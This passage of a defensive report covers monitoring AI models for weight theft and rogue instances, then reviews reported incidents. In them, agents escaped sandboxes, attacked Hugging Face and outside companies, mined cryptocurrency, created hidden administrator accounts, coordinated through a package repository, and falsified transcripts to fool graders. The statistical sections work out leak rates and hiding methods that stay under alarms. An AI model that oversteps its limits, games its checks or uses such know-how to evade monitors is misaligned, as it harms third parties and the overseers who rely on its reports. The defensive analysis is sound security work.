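and resets the total to zero whenever it would be negative. On normal days the subtraction of *r*/2 pulls the total down, so it stays near zero. During a leak, traffic is *r* above the mean on average, and the total climbs by about *r*/2 a day until it reaches the alarm threshold.

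An alarm that looks at one reading at a time ignores earlier readings, which matters most when the change is small. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with simulated data whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after the 500th observation. The change is not visible in a graph of the data, but a cumulative sum (CUSUM) test raised an alarm 60 observations later. Halving the threshold would have made detection faster but would also have caused a false alarm at observation 112.

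Suppose the daily noise is independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ, and the developer accepts one false alarm every γ days on average. The threshold is then about σ² ln(γ)/*r*. Dividing this by the daily climb of *r*/2 gives the expected delay:

days until the alarm ≈ 2σ² ln(γ) ÷ *r*²

A copy of size *S* takes *S*/*r* days to leave, so the alarm typically comes in time only if

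*r* > 2σ² ln(γ) ÷ *S*

For the invented developer's outbound traffic, σ is 50 GB and *S* is 1,000 GB. With one false alarm a year (γ = 365), the critical rate is about 30 GB a day, and a copy sent at that rate takes about 34 days to leave. The table assumes the developer has tuned the CUSUM to each rate.

| Leak per day | Days until the alarm | Days to copy the model | Share of the model gone at the alarm |
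| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 GB | 295 | 100 | All |
| 20 GB | 74 | 50 | All |
| 30 GB | 33 | 33 | Nearly all |
| 50 GB | 12 | 20 | 59% |
| 100 GB | 3 | 10 | 30% |

An alarm that checks each day separately would need a threshold of about 2.8 standard deviations to have the same false-alarm rate. A leak of 30 GB a day would set it off after 68 days on average, twice as long as the copy takes.

For a given average time between false alarms, no other method has a shorter worst-case detection delay than CUSUM, according to *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022). The formula for CUSUM's delay is exact only in the limit, as false alarms become very rare. With one false alarm a year, it overestimates the delay, and a more accurate approximation gives about 19 days for a leak at the critical rate. The developer would therefore catch somewhat slower leaks than the table suggests.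 The delays are averages, so some leaks would finish before the alarm even at the higher rates.

A more practical difficulty is that the developer doesn't know *r*. Bourazas (2026), in the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control*, explains that the amount subtracted each day determines which size of change a CUSUM detects fastest. If the developer tunes it to 30 GB, it subtracts 15 GB a day, so a leak of 10 GB a day doesn't accumulate. A leak of 100 GB a day still triggers the alarm, but after about six days instead of three. Running several CUSUMs with different settings solves most of this problem but causes a few more false alarms.

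CUSUM is better suited to detecting a running instance than a theft, because a theft can finish before it is detected, and a running instance has no such deadline. In the hypothetical cluster of 1,000 accelerators, a daily alarm would miss an unapproved instance on one accelerator, but a CUSUM would find it after about 51 days. Across the whole fleet of 20,000, a CUSUM would take about 16 days to find an instance on eight accelerators. A hidden copy in storage, however, adds its terabyte only once, so a CUSUM of daily growth has no repeated excess to accumulate.

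### Steadier traffic or a more sensitive alarm

The developer can lower the critical rate by accepting more false alarms or by making its traffic more predictable. Accepting more false alarms helps little, because γ appears only inside a logarithm. Allowing one false alarm a month instead of one a year lowers the critical rate from 30 to 17 GB a day. Halving σ instead lowers it from 30 to about 7 GB a day with no more false alarms, and a copy would then take about 136 days. Achieving the same result by changing the alarm alone would mean accepting a false alarm roughly every four days.

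σ here is the variation that remains after the developer has subtracted everything it can explain. A 200 GB backup that runs on Tuesdays adds nothing to σ if the schedule is in the ledger. The developer also knows how many tokens it has served, so it can predict much of its outbound traffic from those and monitor only the difference.

*Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe et al., 2026) reaches the same conclusion for radio signals. In its model, a watcher subtracts all the public transmissions it can predict before looking for a hidden one. How much a sender can hide depends on the variance of the noise that remains. If that variance changes over time, the sender does best by hiding the most when it is highest, which suggests that a developer should steady its most erratic traffic first. The results require the watcher to know the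 variance, but a developer can only estimate it.

Metering each site separately also reduces σ. If the developer's traffic were split evenly among 20 independent sites, each would have a standard deviation of about 11 GB. Even after allowing for false alarms at all 20 sites, the critical rate at a single site would be about 2 GB a day. An intruder who controlled all 20 sites could spread the leak among them, so the developer would also need to keep the CUSUM on the total.

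Compression helps the intruder because the critical rate is inversely proportional to *S*, which makes it eight times as high for a copy compressed to 125 GB. At 25 GB a day, transferring such a copy out would take five days, while the expected delay before an alarm is 47 days.

### Correlated noise and baselines that move

All these figures assume that each day's traffic is independent of the day before, but real traffic often isn't. A product launch or a large customer's project can raise it for weeks, and a CUSUM designed for independent noise will add up the excess as if it were a leak. Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017) report in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* that many studies have found standard alarms give seriously misleading results on data like this.

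Correlation also makes it less useful to wait. The standard deviation of total traffic over *n* days is

σ × *n*^*H*

where *H*, the Hurst exponent, is 0.5 for independent noise and higher when busy periods persist. Most studies of internet traffic put it at around 0.8, according to *The Dynamics of Internet Traffic* (2008). Over 34 days, the invented developer's total would vary by about 290 GB if *H* were 0.5, so a missing terabyte would be 3.4 standard deviations. If *H* were 0.8, the total would vary by about 840 GB, and the same terabyte would be only 1.2. The second figure may be too gloomy. A classic study of an office network, quoted in *A practical guide to measuring the Hurst parameter*, found bursts on every time scale from milliseconds to hours, but that says little about daily totals. A developer would have to measure its own.

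The usual remedy is to predict each day's traffic from the previous day's and apply the CUSUM to the prediction errors, which should be independent. However, a steady leak raises the previous day's traffic too, so the prediction includes part of it. If half of each day's deviation carries over to the next, only half of the leak appears in the errors after the first day. The errors vary less than the traffic itself, which offsets some of this loss, but the expected delay still triples. The critical rate rises to nearly 90 GB a day, and at that rate a copy takes only 11 days.

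A baseline that the developer updates automatically has a similar weakness. Suppose it is the average of the last 30 days, and a leak of 30 GB a day begins. After a month, every day in the average includes the leak, so the leak no longer shows up as an excess over the baseline. By then the CUSUM's total would have risen by at most about 120 GB on average, a quarter of the roughly 490 GB needed for an alarm, so the leak could continue indefinitely.

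*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) studies attackers who deliberately shift a detector's baseline by feeding it misleading data. An earlier, optimistic analysis by Nelson and Joseph found that if a detector keeps using all its past data, the amount of misleading data an attacker needs grows exponentially with the size of the shift. But such a detector also adjusts slowly to legitimate changes, and many real detectors use only recent data.

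Freezing the baseline wouldn't work for long either. If legitimate traffic grew by 5 percent a month, after one month it would be 50 GB a day above the old baseline, which is more than the leak. It would be better to calculate the baseline from known causes of traffic, such as tokens served and transfers approved, so that it rises only when the developer knows why. The developer could also keep an old baseline for comparison and ask someone to explain the difference every few months.

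### The square-root law

Research on hidden communication provides a more general limit. In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) consider someone who wants to send a radio message without a watcher noticing the transmission. The sender can hide a number of bits proportional to √*n* in *n* uses of a noisy channel. If the sender tries to hide much more, then as *n* grows, either the watcher becomes almost certain to detect the transmission or the recipient can't read it reliably.

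The reason is easiest to see with traffic totals. After *n* days, independent noise has added up to about σ√*n*, while a constant leak has added up to *rn*. The leak eventually outgrows the noise unless the intruder keeps lowering the daily rate. To stay within one standard deviation of the normal total, the intruder can take no more than

σ × √*n*

or 50 GB in one day, 500 GB in 100 days and 1,000 GB in 400 days. Four times as long allows only twice as much. If the developer halved σ, the full terabyte would take 1,600 days. A copy compressed to 125 GB, on the other hand, would take about a week.

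A leak of one standard deviation can still be detected some of the time. With the best possible test on the totals, the false-positive and miss rates would add up to about 62 percent, compared with 100 percent for random guessing. But a developer that wanted very few false alarms would miss nearly all such leaks.

The radio result assumes that the noise is independent and Gaussian, and that the sender and recipient share a long enough secret that the watcher doesn't have. It also assumes that the watcher knows everything else, including the statistics of the noise and the sender's method. If the sender doesn't know a minimum level for the watcher's noise, the sender can hide slightly less. Some of these assumptions can be relaxed. For example, *Covert Communication over Two Types of Additive Noise Channels* (2023) shows that the law still holds when the noise is correlated, as long as it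 is Gaussian.

In *Fundamental Limits of Covert Packet Insertion* (2019), Soltani, Goeckel and colleagues study a situation much closer to egress monitoring. An authorized sender's packets travel along a network at random times, and an intruder inserts extra ones. If the watcher expects *N* packets, the intruder can hide a number proportional to √*N*. For purely random arrivals, a packet count is enough to catch an intruder who adds many more than that. Soltani and colleagues assume that the watcher can't tell who sent a packet. A developer often can, so the limit applies to tests on packet totals but not to a rule that blocks every transfer without an approved owner.

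A similar law applies to steganography. In *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010), the sender hides a message in a file of *n* independent random bits, which slightly changes how often the bits are 1. The amount the sender can safely hide is proportional to √*n*. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) extends the proof to files in which each element depends on the one before, as neighboring pixels in a photograph do.

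These proofs assume that the sender's knowledge of normal files is imperfect. A sender who knew exactly what normal files looked like could imitate them perfectly, and the safe amount would then be proportional to *n*. The standard theory also assumes, unrealistically, that the detector has perfect knowledge. *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* (Ker, 2010) finds a parallel law for detectors that don't. It therefore matters to an AI developer who can read the monitoring data, because an agent with access to months of traffic records might learn the normal pattern as well as the security team does.

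The law also doesn't cover changes that leave the totals the same. *Covert Communications on Renewal Packet Channels* (2016) shows that someone who can only delay existing packets, without adding any, can hide information in their timing, and that the amount grows in proportion to the time available. An intruder who hides weights in the wording of ordinary responses doesn't have to add bytes either. A CUSUM on outbound traffic would then have no excess to accumulate, so the developer needs to collect evidence from the responses.

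### Collecting evidence across responses

Rinberg and colleagues' check replays responses on a trusted server and compares the tokens. A single response isn't always enough to expose an intruder, because harmless rounding differences also cause some mismatches.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) combines the evidence from many responses. Between 41 and 87 percent of harmless responses contained at least one disagreement, depending on the model, so just counting disagreements would be almost useless. But most occurred where the two leading tokens were nearly tied. Roughly 10 to 40 percent of tokens disagreed in the closest ties, compared with less than 0.1 percent where the gap between the two was widest. A disagreement across a wide gap is therefore much more suspicious.

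Their monitor keeps a score for each of seven gap sizes. Every score starts at 1, and after each response the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ × (*A* − *q*)

where *A* is 1 if the response contains a disagreement at least that wide and 0 if it doesn't, *q* is an upper estimate of how often harmless responses do, and λ controls the size of the step. If *q* is 10 percent, the largest step the monitor allows multiplies the score by 5.5 after a suspicious response and by 0.5 after any other. With suspicious responses 10 percent of the time, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so harmless traffic gives the score no tendency to grow.

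The score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair or unfavorable bets. The gambler's chance of ever reaching $200 is at most 1 in 200. The monitor raises an alarm when the average of the seven scores reaches 200, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 0.5 percent. Allowing another 0.5 percent for a mistake in estimating *q* brings the limit to 1 percent over the monitor's whole lifetime, whereas a CUSUM keeps producing false alarms about every γ days.

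The researchers tested the monitor on four open-weight models, using 1,000 simulated streams of 250 responses for each setting. When the intruder didn't know the random seed, and so couldn't tell which token the trusted server expected, the monitor caught every stream. The median alarm came after 6 to 14 responses, depending on the model. The monitor did much worse against an intruder who knew the seed, though that intruder could hide data only in the closest ties. The table shows the share of those streams that the monitor caught, with the number of hidden bits per token in parentheses.

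| Model | Lowest rate | Middle rate | Highest rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% (0.007) | 46% (0.018) | 100% (0.036) |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% (0.010) | 100% (0.026) | 100% (0.047) |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% (0.010) | 0% (0.024) | 2% (0.046) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% (0.007) | 0% (0.017) | 0% (0.030) |

No harmless stream raised an alarm. The last two models are *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their weights for each token. They had more harmless disagreements across wide gaps, which made the intruder harder to detect. Rounding differences might change which weights such a model uses, but four models are too few to show that this is the cause.

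Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested an alarm based on Rinberg and colleagues' rule, which classifies each token as safe, suspicious or dangerous. The rule doesn't specify how to combine tokens, so the test version raised an alarm at the first dangerous one. It fired on 98 to 100 percent of the harmless streams and on none of the streams from the intruder without the seed. That intruder always chose high-ranking tokens, which the rule never classifies as dangerous, whereas harmless rounding occasionally affected a low-ranking one. This way of using the rule failed, but a developer could combine its classifications more carefully.

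The new monitor's guarantee also depends on the developer calibrating it while the servers are known to be honest, and on the mix of prompts, the model and the hardware staying the same afterwards. In the tests, the theft began with the first monitored response. A theft that began after a million harmless responses could take much longer to detect, because the monitor estimates the current rate of disagreements from all earlier responses. Restarting it periodically would help, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

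More calibration data would probably make the monitor more sensitive. The researchers estimated *q* from 125 responses per model. With so few, a kind of disagreement that never occurred among them could still affect up to 5.6 percent of harmless responses, and the monitor has to allow for that rate. A developer with millions of responses could use a much lower limit.

The undetected thefts were slow. At 0.03 bits per token, an intruder who controlled all 500 billion tokens that the hypothetical developer generates each day could remove about 1.9 GB a day, so stealing the 1 TB model would take nearly a year and a half. Stealing the 32-byte key to an encrypted backup of the weights would take only about 8,400 tokens, or about 30 responses as long as Qwen3-30B-A3B's in the tests.

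## From alarm to shutdown: what real incidents show

In the incidents AI developers have disclosed so far, people sometimes mistook the first signals for ordinary faults. In at least one case, they understood the signal correctly but let the work continue.

### The steps after an alarm

The first step is triage, and software can do much of it. AI agents make triage harder because their normal work often looks like an intrusion. The security company Sophos found that ordinary agents set off rules meant to catch attackers, since both make network calls, start extra processes and use similar commands.

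The next step is *attribution*, which connects the alarm to a job and the job to a model. If each agent has its own credential, software can look this up. If agents share one, investigators may have to compare the times of alerts with the times each job used the network. Suppose 1,000 jobs are running and each uses the network a tenth of the time. A single alert will coincide with about 100 of them by chance. With five alerts, the expected number of unrelated jobs that coincide with all five is 1,000 × 0.1⁵, or 0.01. A job that matches every time is very likely responsible, if the jobs' schedules are independent.

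*Containment* means stopping the harm, for example by blocking outbound traffic, pausing the job or revoking its credentials. Pausing is usually better than shutting a machine down, because it preserves the evidence in memory.

The last step is to search for copies, accounts, keys, scheduled jobs and anything else the job left behind, because stopping the job does not remove them.

| Step | What software can do alone | What probably needs a person |
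| --- | --- | --- |
| Triage | Check the alarm against approved jobs and group duplicates | Decide whether unusual activity is acceptable |
| Attribution | Match credentials, machines and times | Resolve shared credentials and falsified logs |
| Containment | Block undeclared traffic or pause one job | Stop a whole model or a service that others depend on |
| Search | List copies, accounts and jobs that nobody approved | Decide what to delete and what to keep as evidence |

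Developers don't seem to have published what a wrongful stop costs, but we can estimate it roughly for the hypothetical developer. At $2 per accelerator-hour, pausing a job on eight accelerators for half an hour wastes $8. Pausing the whole fleet of 20,000 wastes $40,000 an hour, before counting any customers who lose service. Killing a job costs more than pausing it, because the job also loses its work since the last checkpoint. Automatic stops are therefore easiest to justify when they affect one job and are easy to reverse.

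### ROME: firewall alerts on training servers

In *Let It Flow* (2025), a team affiliated with Alibaba describes how ROME, its experimental agent, mined cryptocurrency during training. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the team's training servers. Some were attempts to probe or reach machines on the internal network, and some looked like cryptomining traffic.

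The team first treated this as an ordinary security problem, such as a misconfigured egress control or an outside intruder. That was sensible, since intruders in cloud accounts often mine cryptocurrency. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs.

The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with its own system records and the logs of the agent's training. The model was being trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which it attempts tasks and receives rewards for succeeding. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular attempts in which the agent was using tools and running code. In the model's logs for those attempts, the team found that the agent had started the activity itself, although it had been neither requested nor needed for its tasks.

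The investigation found that the agent had opened a tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, which could have let someone outside control the machine. The agent had also diverted GPUs from training to cryptocurrency mining.

The first signal came from the network rather than from compute accounting. The team's account doesn't say how many GPUs were involved or how long the mining lasted, so it is hard to tell whether a compute alarm would have worked. ROME's training setup might have made such an alarm less sensitive. It switched GPUs between generating attempts at tasks and updating the weights. Most attempts finished quickly, but a few ran much longer and left many GPUs underused. Mining during those gaps would have slowed training very little, and a simple meter of GPU use might have shown it as improved efficiency. But the training software tracked when each GPU should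 have been waiting, so a GPU that was busy at those times would have been a mismatch worth checking.

The team responded partly by changing the training. It sorted the unsafe behavior in its logs into categories, built tasks that contained similar temptations, and produced examples of an agent completing those tasks safely.

### A timeline of signals at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well models find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents ran in isolated sandboxes without direct internet access. They could install software from an internal package repository called Artifactory, and they began using it to leave messages for one another. They later reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

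The scale was considerable. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main message board, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. (Greenblatt is the researcher who proposed the upload limits described earlier.)

The technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026 makes it possible to list the signals in order:

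| Date in 2026 | Signal | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 20 | An agent wrote a stray file to the package repository | No known response at the time |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw unauthorized internet access | The significance didn't reach the leaders who handled the July 5 incident |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool detected an agent probing the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and let the run continue |
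| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity made the repository unavailable | Responders found a persistent unauthorized account and rebuilt the repository |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool detected unusual identity-related requests | Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |
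| July 29 | Someone found another checkpoint from the same model family still in use | OpenAI shut it down |

The April date comes from the event table at the end of the report. The main narrative starts on May 8, when an agent that couldn't reach the files it needed for a task also wrote a file to the repository. Neither file did any damage, and only an unusually strict rule would have raised an alarm about them.

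The June 27 alert is more instructive. The alert was correct, and the responders correctly connected the probing to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the repository as a message board. But the on-call staff advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary, perhaps because probing is expected in a hacking test. This shows the danger of treating an alarm as a benign trigger when the activity is only partly legitimate. The day before, agents had obtained administrator access to the repository and created two accounts for themselves. Anyone who compared the repository's list of administrators with the people who should have been on it would have found both accounts.

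The agents kept that access until their own activity overloaded the repository late on July 4. While restoring the service, responders found an unauthorized account, unauthorized repositories and scripts that could run commands. They took the system offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. This was good incident response for a software vulnerability, and OpenAI reported the vulnerability to the vendor the next day. The team had fixed the vulnerability the agents had used, but the agents still had the same reasons to look for another. Hacking tests resumed on July 7, and by just after midnight UTC on July 8, less than two days after the rebuilt repository came online, agents had reached the internet again.

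OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company didn't yet understand what the message board and the internet access implied for containment. Different people had seen different parts of the problem.

### The alarm that led to the shutdown

The July 19 alarm came six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. It went off at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets from a cloud service that stores passwords and keys, took control of a machine that ran the repository, and created another administrator account. Even a timely alarm can therefore leave an agent several hours to do serious damage.

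June 27 and July 4, a public holiday, were Saturdays, and July 19 was a Sunday. The published accounts don't establish whether weekend staffing slowed OpenAI down, but an agent can be as active on a weekend as on a weekday.

Attribution took another day and involved some luck. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account, so OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them because of an intrusion into its own systems. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI discovered that the two companies were investigating the same incident. Three days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a possible victim.

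In the first hours of July 20, responders stopped six workloads that models had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. They also blocked ExploitGym from running and cut most outbound traffic from the research environment. OpenAI later removed the package repository from that environment.

By July 23, staff had reported that all workloads using the internal model's family were shut down, and OpenAI had locked down the weights. On July 29 it found one more of the family's checkpoints, which had been receiving little traffic. This may have been an ordinary checkpoint that nobody remembered, and OpenAI doesn't describe it as a hidden copy. But a developer that takes six days to find its own forgotten checkpoint could easily take longer to find one that a model had hidden.

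Small files left behind by agents can matter as much as running copies. On July 19, agents powered by a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the repository's cache, and used them to regain administrator access. This didn't require the earlier agents to keep any program running, and a search for active jobs would have missed the leftover files. To prevent such a return, responders have to replace every key an intruder could have read and delete the accounts the intruder created.

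Investigators also have to be careful with the agents' own logs. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts the researchers evaluated. One technique made it look as though an agent had run a different command. The falsifications were small, and the agents made them to fool the test's automatic scorer. OpenAI, however, says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements are hard to reconcile, though they may refer to different logs. A developer would be safer checking transcripts against network and machine records that the agents can't edit.

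### How Hugging Face detected the intrusion

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an AI system detected the attack. The company uses language models to sort through its security records, and a combination of signals pointed to the intrusion. The disclosure also says the company changed its alerting system so that a serious signal now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

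According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several layers of Hugging Face's security software produced signals during the attack, but nothing raised their priority, so nobody connected them at the time. TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* gives a slightly different account, in which the software connected the signals but didn't alert the on-call team. SANS, a security training organization, adds that each early probe was too minor to escalate.

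The attack was also fast. The agents took about 17,600 recorded actions between July 9 and July 13, 44 percent of them on Saturday, July 11. They went from running commands on one server to having administrator access on several clusters in less than 13 hours.

Hugging Face reconstructed the agents' actions partly from logs it retrieved from an outside machine they had used as a base. It matched these with records from its own platform, according to the company's summary, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The agents had disguised much of their data, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Network flow logs recorded too little traffic for the agents to have stolen an entire internal database.

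Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards unexpectedly blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, and the analysis then took hours instead of days. A developer that plans to use AI for triage should test it on realistic attack records before an incident.

### Thirty minutes to dismiss an alert

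OpenAI made several changes that resemble the tripwires described in earlier sections. It now checks approved network connections for unusual amounts of data, known as *volumetric detection*, and for other signs of intrusion and theft. It is also adding decoys, more sensors on individual machines, and consistent baseline monitoring of identities, networks and the control plane. It is developing a tool to find and halt tests across the company by workload, agent type or test type.

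The most significant change may be OpenAI's rule for handling alerts from *chain-of-thought monitoring*, in which software reads a model's written reasoning and its actions. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the software finding something concerning, and the most severe alerts page responders at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity.

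The new rule requires a good enough reason to continue a run, whereas in June the run continued because nobody thought there was enough reason to stop it. The rule wouldn't automatically have covered the June 27 alert, which came from a cybersecurity tool. It also depends on what people count as a false positive. A responder who considered the network probing normal for a hacking test might have dismissed it, even though it was real.

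OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but it is easier to recognize an attack after studying it. The company says it used hindsight from the incident to make its retrospective reviews better at recognizing this type of behavior.

The rule isn't fully automatic either, because people decide whether to pause, although OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test if the people it paged didn't respond quickly. Together, the two half-hour periods allow up to an hour. An unapproved instance on eight accelerators would use only eight accelerator-hours in that time, but a 1 TB transfer at 10 gigabits per second would finish in 13 minutes. If the hypothetical developer also had an egress cap that limited outbound data to a rate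 of 1,200 GB a day, an intruder could send at most 50 GB in the hour, or a twentieth of the model, plus any burst allowance.

The cost of such a rule seems manageable. If a false alarm paused a 512-accelerator job for two hours every week, it would waste about $106,000 a year at $2 per accelerator-hour, compared with roughly $350 million for the developer's whole fleet. The real stop in July was far broader, because OpenAI halted all training and inference for the internal model and its derivatives and delayed its most advanced reinforcement-learning runs. A mistaken shutdown on that scale would be much more expensive, which is a good reason to leave that decision to people.

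### Anthropic's incidents and the missing alarms

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that OpenAI's incident disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to review its past hacking tests. Anthropic began reading transcripts on July 23 and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, after finding signs that Claude had reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In each, a Claude model had broken into a real organization's systems. The prompts had described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

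The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, so about three months had passed. In September 2026, Anthropic published an alignment assessment that added a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's first search had missed it, and staff found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR.

| Model | What it did | How Anthropic found it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as a fictional target | July review of transcripts |
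| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package | July review of transcripts |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's systems, then stopped | July review of transcripts |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems | August scan of transcripts missed in July |

No live alarm at Anthropic detected any of these incidents, and the affected organizations it contacted about the first three hadn't noticed them either. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so there would have been time to intervene. The only control known to have worked promptly was at PyPI, the public site where Mythos 5 published its package. PyPI automatically removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it.

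Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million that contained signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those and found no other cases as serious. The search was thorough, but transcripts are awkward evidence of network activity because they can mention a web address that the model never contacted. A firewall or flow log can record the connection itself.

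These tests were well suited to a resource limit of zero because the machines weren't supposed to reach the internet. The first outbound connection could have triggered an automatic block, however the model interpreted its surroundings. Anthropic says that checking the internet paths beforehand, monitoring the runs live or reviewing the network logs more thoroughly could have revealed the problem sooner.

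A model's claims also can't stop an alarm triggered by a byte count. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old transcripts, the live blocking monitors reliably caught the behavior, but the monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly said it was in a simulation, which led those monitors to conclude that the harm wasn't real.

A limit of zero on outbound traffic works only when the model isn't supposed to have internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident, which the UK's AI Security Institute reported on August 4, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet during a test that deliberately gave it access. Outbound traffic was normal in that test, so the test needed a list of permitted destinations and actions.

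### What resource accounting would have added

None of the published accounts of these incidents describes a model copying its own weights. Anthropic says Claude didn't exfiltrate itself in the three incidents it disclosed in July. These incidents therefore didn't really test the large signals that a stolen or hidden copy should produce. Most of the persistence that did occur was of the smallest kind, such as accounts, scripts, keys and messages.

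Totals would have revealed very little of it. If the 70,000 messages and files on OpenAI's main message board averaged a kilobyte each, they would have come to 70 MB. Many were smaller, because the agents wrote messages in the names of folders. The largest single download OpenAI describes was a 731 MB file from Hugging Face. That is about 1.5 percent of one standard deviation of the hypothetical developer's daily outbound traffic, and a download would not have counted toward that traffic because it is inbound.

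The compute balance wouldn't have helped much either. The agents were running inside approved tests, and OpenAI had deliberately given some of them very large budgets for reasoning. Long runs without a correct answer were also normal, since 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

Counts of things that shouldn't exist look much more promising:

| Count that should be zero | What it could have revealed | Possible gain |
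| --- | --- | --- |
| Files in the package repository that match no approved package | The first stray file at OpenAI | 68 days before the June 27 alert |
| Administrator accounts without an approved owner | The two accounts that agents created on June 26 | 9 days before responders investigated the outage |
| Outbound connections from a test without internet access | Claude's access to the internet | Months, in all four Anthropic incidents |
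| GPUs busy while the training software has them waiting | ROME's mining, if it used such gaps | Unknown |
| Accelerators still holding a model after its shutdown | The leftover OpenAI checkpoint, if it was loaded | Up to 6 days |

These gains depend on someone checking promptly and taking the result seriously, which the June 27 alert makes doubtful. The first check would also take some work, because a package repository legitimately adds files whenever someone requests new software. The last check would be easier, since even a checkpoint with little traffic uses accelerator memory while it is loaded.

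Outbound connections would have been harder to interpret at OpenAI than at Anthropic, because the agents' traffic left through the package repository, which was allowed to contact outside servers. Blocking all outbound traffic would have stopped the repository from working, so OpenAI would have needed to check each destination against the short list of sites that supply software packages. On July 8, the first outside site that agents reached through the rebuilt repository was a public bug tracker, which would not belong on that list.
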